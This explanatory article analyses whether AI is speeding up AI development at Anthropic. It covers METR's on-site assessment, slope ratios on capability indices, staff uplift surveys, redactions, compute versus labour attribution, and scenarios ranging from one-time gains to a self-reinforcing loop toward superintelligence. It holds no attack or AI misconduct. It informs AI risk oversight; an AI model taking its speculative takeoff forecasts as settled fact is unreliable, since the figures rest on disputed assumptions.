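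Anthropic looks for a speed-up with much the same method that Ho and colleagues used for 2024. It fits two straight lines, joined at a chosen earlier model, to its best models' scores and divides the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gave very different slope ratios depending on where the lines met. When they met at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. When they met at Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

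The ratios differ so much because the speed-up depended on a single model. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. The pace rose by about 15 points a year if the extra points built up over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, and by 35 if they built up over the two months since Opus 4.6. The score was also imprecise because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview.

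Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored about 1 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't set a record or affect the ratio.

### Why did Mythos Preview score so high?

Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus, which could explain why Opus 4.7 stayed near the old trend. A larger model usually takes more computing power to train, and a company can't keep increasing its spending unusually fast. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Mythos Preview's training run used about 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend.

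Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, and said its interviews with them confirmed that they had made these advances without significant help from AI. It withheld the details. Tuning to internal tests could also have raised the score, because most of the benchmarks were Anthropic's own.

Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about whether AI was already helping to speed up AI development at Anthropic. It followed Mythos Preview by nine days, which is far too short for help from Mythos Preview to show up in it, even if staff had been using Mythos Preview internally for some weeks.

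Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the 130 answers averaged about 4 times. The company calculated that this uplift sped up overall progress by a factor of less than 2, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what staff reported. Greenblatt estimated that a true fourfold uplift would speed up progress 1.75 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, his estimate implies that an uplift of less than 6 times would double the pace.

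Greenblatt doubted that the uplift was really fourfold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explains that AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

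METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had missed in its argument.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

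METR's assessment of 5 November drew on much better evidence. A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, computing power, staffing and AI use. It did not ask for access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer it.

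METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The scores of unreleased models were especially useful. A model can speed up work inside Anthropic for weeks before its public release, so METR recorded when each model became available to most employees. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos Preview could still explain the scores of the public models alone, but that the internal models' scores make this explanation implausible. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

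The ratio of 1.9 compares the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. At that rate, the last year brought almost two years' worth of earlier progress. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis raised the same problem about the 2024 speed-up.

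The ratio also depends on the choice of companies, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Most of the team concluded from the index and the confidential evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3, a range that reflects their judgement rather than a statistical interval. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

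METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

Most of AI's contribution came from helping people. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Working on its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

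In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would speed up overall progress only about 1.6 times by Anthropic's spring calculation, or 2.7 times by Greenblatt's.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. Both findings would matter a great deal for forecasts of takeoff, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

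### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR reports that it could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other developers speed up.

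Some of the redactions affect the central question. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation of the acceleration other than AI, but the company removed that explanation from the published version.

Readers can compare the AECI trend with the public ECI and try other ways of drawing the trend lines, but nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the AECI because most of its benchmarks are internal. Based on the published evidence, progress has likely sped up, to between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace. To accept the narrower conclusion that the pace has about doubled, mainly because of AI, readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks they should.

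The assessment is easier to trust because METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and disclosed both its conflict of interest and the extent of the redactions. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

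Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2, although Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident because its most concrete tests were saturating. The private version that METR read included useful detail that Anthropic had left out of its public statements. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

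The difference between slightly below and slightly above 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lists two conditions for meeting it. Progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

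METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Help from AI or more chips?

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Companies also need computing power to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% gives AI the credit for some of that. He uses an equation from Greenblatt:

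software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers 1.8 times as productive. If research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.8^0.55, or about 1.38. But a company whose researchers have more ideas than they can test has a good reason to buy or reassign chips. If it also multiplies its research compute by 1.8, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.8.

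On this accounting, labour gets 55% of the credit and research compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in that ratio gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, and the remaining 20% is due to other factors. Some interviews support the idea that more chips were needed. One researcher told METR that ideas and computing power were now the only bottlenecks, because writing code no longer held the work back.

The split depends on how much additional research compute costs. If the cost rises steeply as the company takes chips away from training or customers, the company will add fewer chips to research, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute, and nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

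METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI had made them worth running, the whole 80% might have disappeared without AI, and METR's figure would be right in that sense. But much of the acceleration would also have disappeared if a regulator had frozen research compute. The two effects overlap, so their shares needn't add up to 100%.

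Controlled experiments can measure the labour part more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, working about 1.8 times as fast.

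That is the gain from a better AI model over an older one, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the experiment covered only one task, optimising code, which has a measurable result and which AI is good at. Choosing which experiment to run may have sped up far less. Even if all research labour became 1.8 times as productive, Greenblatt's equation would give an overall speed-up of only 1.38 with fixed research compute.

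### Did Anthropic catch up with OpenAI?

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The industry's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 because of OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. That change is visible in public scores, without any internal models.

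Each of the two companies has doubled its rate of improvement once. The best systems are not improving four times as fast as before 2024, the rate expected if coding agents had given the industry a second doubling. Anthropic's doubling could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that the other company made a year earlier.

This account fits the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other developers. It also casts doubt on Anthropic's baseline, because a company that was slow to adopt a method will seem to accelerate when it does. But the account relies on sparse public scores, and it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. Reinforcement learning could explain the start of the bend in late 2025, when METR also thought other factors were important, and help from AI could have kept the pace high in 2026.

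### A jump, a faster pace or a loop?

A self-reinforcing loop requires each new model to speed up research further, by enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Even if AI caused the entire speed-up, that wouldn't prove such a loop had begun, because an AI tool could double the speed of research once without increasing it again.

Suppose a company used to gain 15 index points a year and then gains 14 points in six months. In the table's one-time gain scenario, the company gains an extra 6.5 points over those six months, perhaps because it applies a new training method to one model after another, and then returns to its old pace. In the steady scenario, it continues at 28 points a year. In the loop scenario, its pace doubles every year.

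| Months since the change | One-time gain | Steady faster pace | Self-reinforcing loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 | 18 | 21 | 23 |
| 12 | 22 | 28 | 34 |
| 18 | 29 | 42 | 62 |
| 24 | 37 | 56 | 101 |

The paths are almost identical for the first six months. At nine months, the loop is only 2 points ahead of the steady path, less than the 3-point uncertainty in a leading system's public ECI. After two years, the loop is 45 points ahead. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on which path is right. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

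METR had about a year of data after the bend, and the newest models in that data made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. A mixture of the two remains possible, since dprkay (2026) reports in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits METR's chart well. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would amount to super-exponential growth in time horizons, but dprkay acknowledges that the bends could be noise.

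Anthropic's next few models could help distinguish between these possibilities. In dprkay's charts, recent Opus models improve by about 35 points a year and Mythos models by 27 to 29. The Opus line starts lower, so the two would soon cross. If Opus is improving quickly because Anthropic trains it on the outputs of Mythos models, its progress should slow as it catches up. A steeper Mythos line would be better evidence of a loop. Testing either explanation will require harder benchmarks, since Anthropic's current ones are increasingly saturated.

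Other companies' results would test nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time. If Anthropic was only catching up, OpenAI should continue at its post-2024 pace and Anthropic should settle into a steady pace.

METR could test whether AI's own contribution is growing by repeating its experiment with each new model, on tasks that include choosing what to investigate. Anthropic could publish how much computing power it uses for research. If progress kept accelerating while that computing power grew no faster than before, hardware growth would be a poor explanation for the acceleration.
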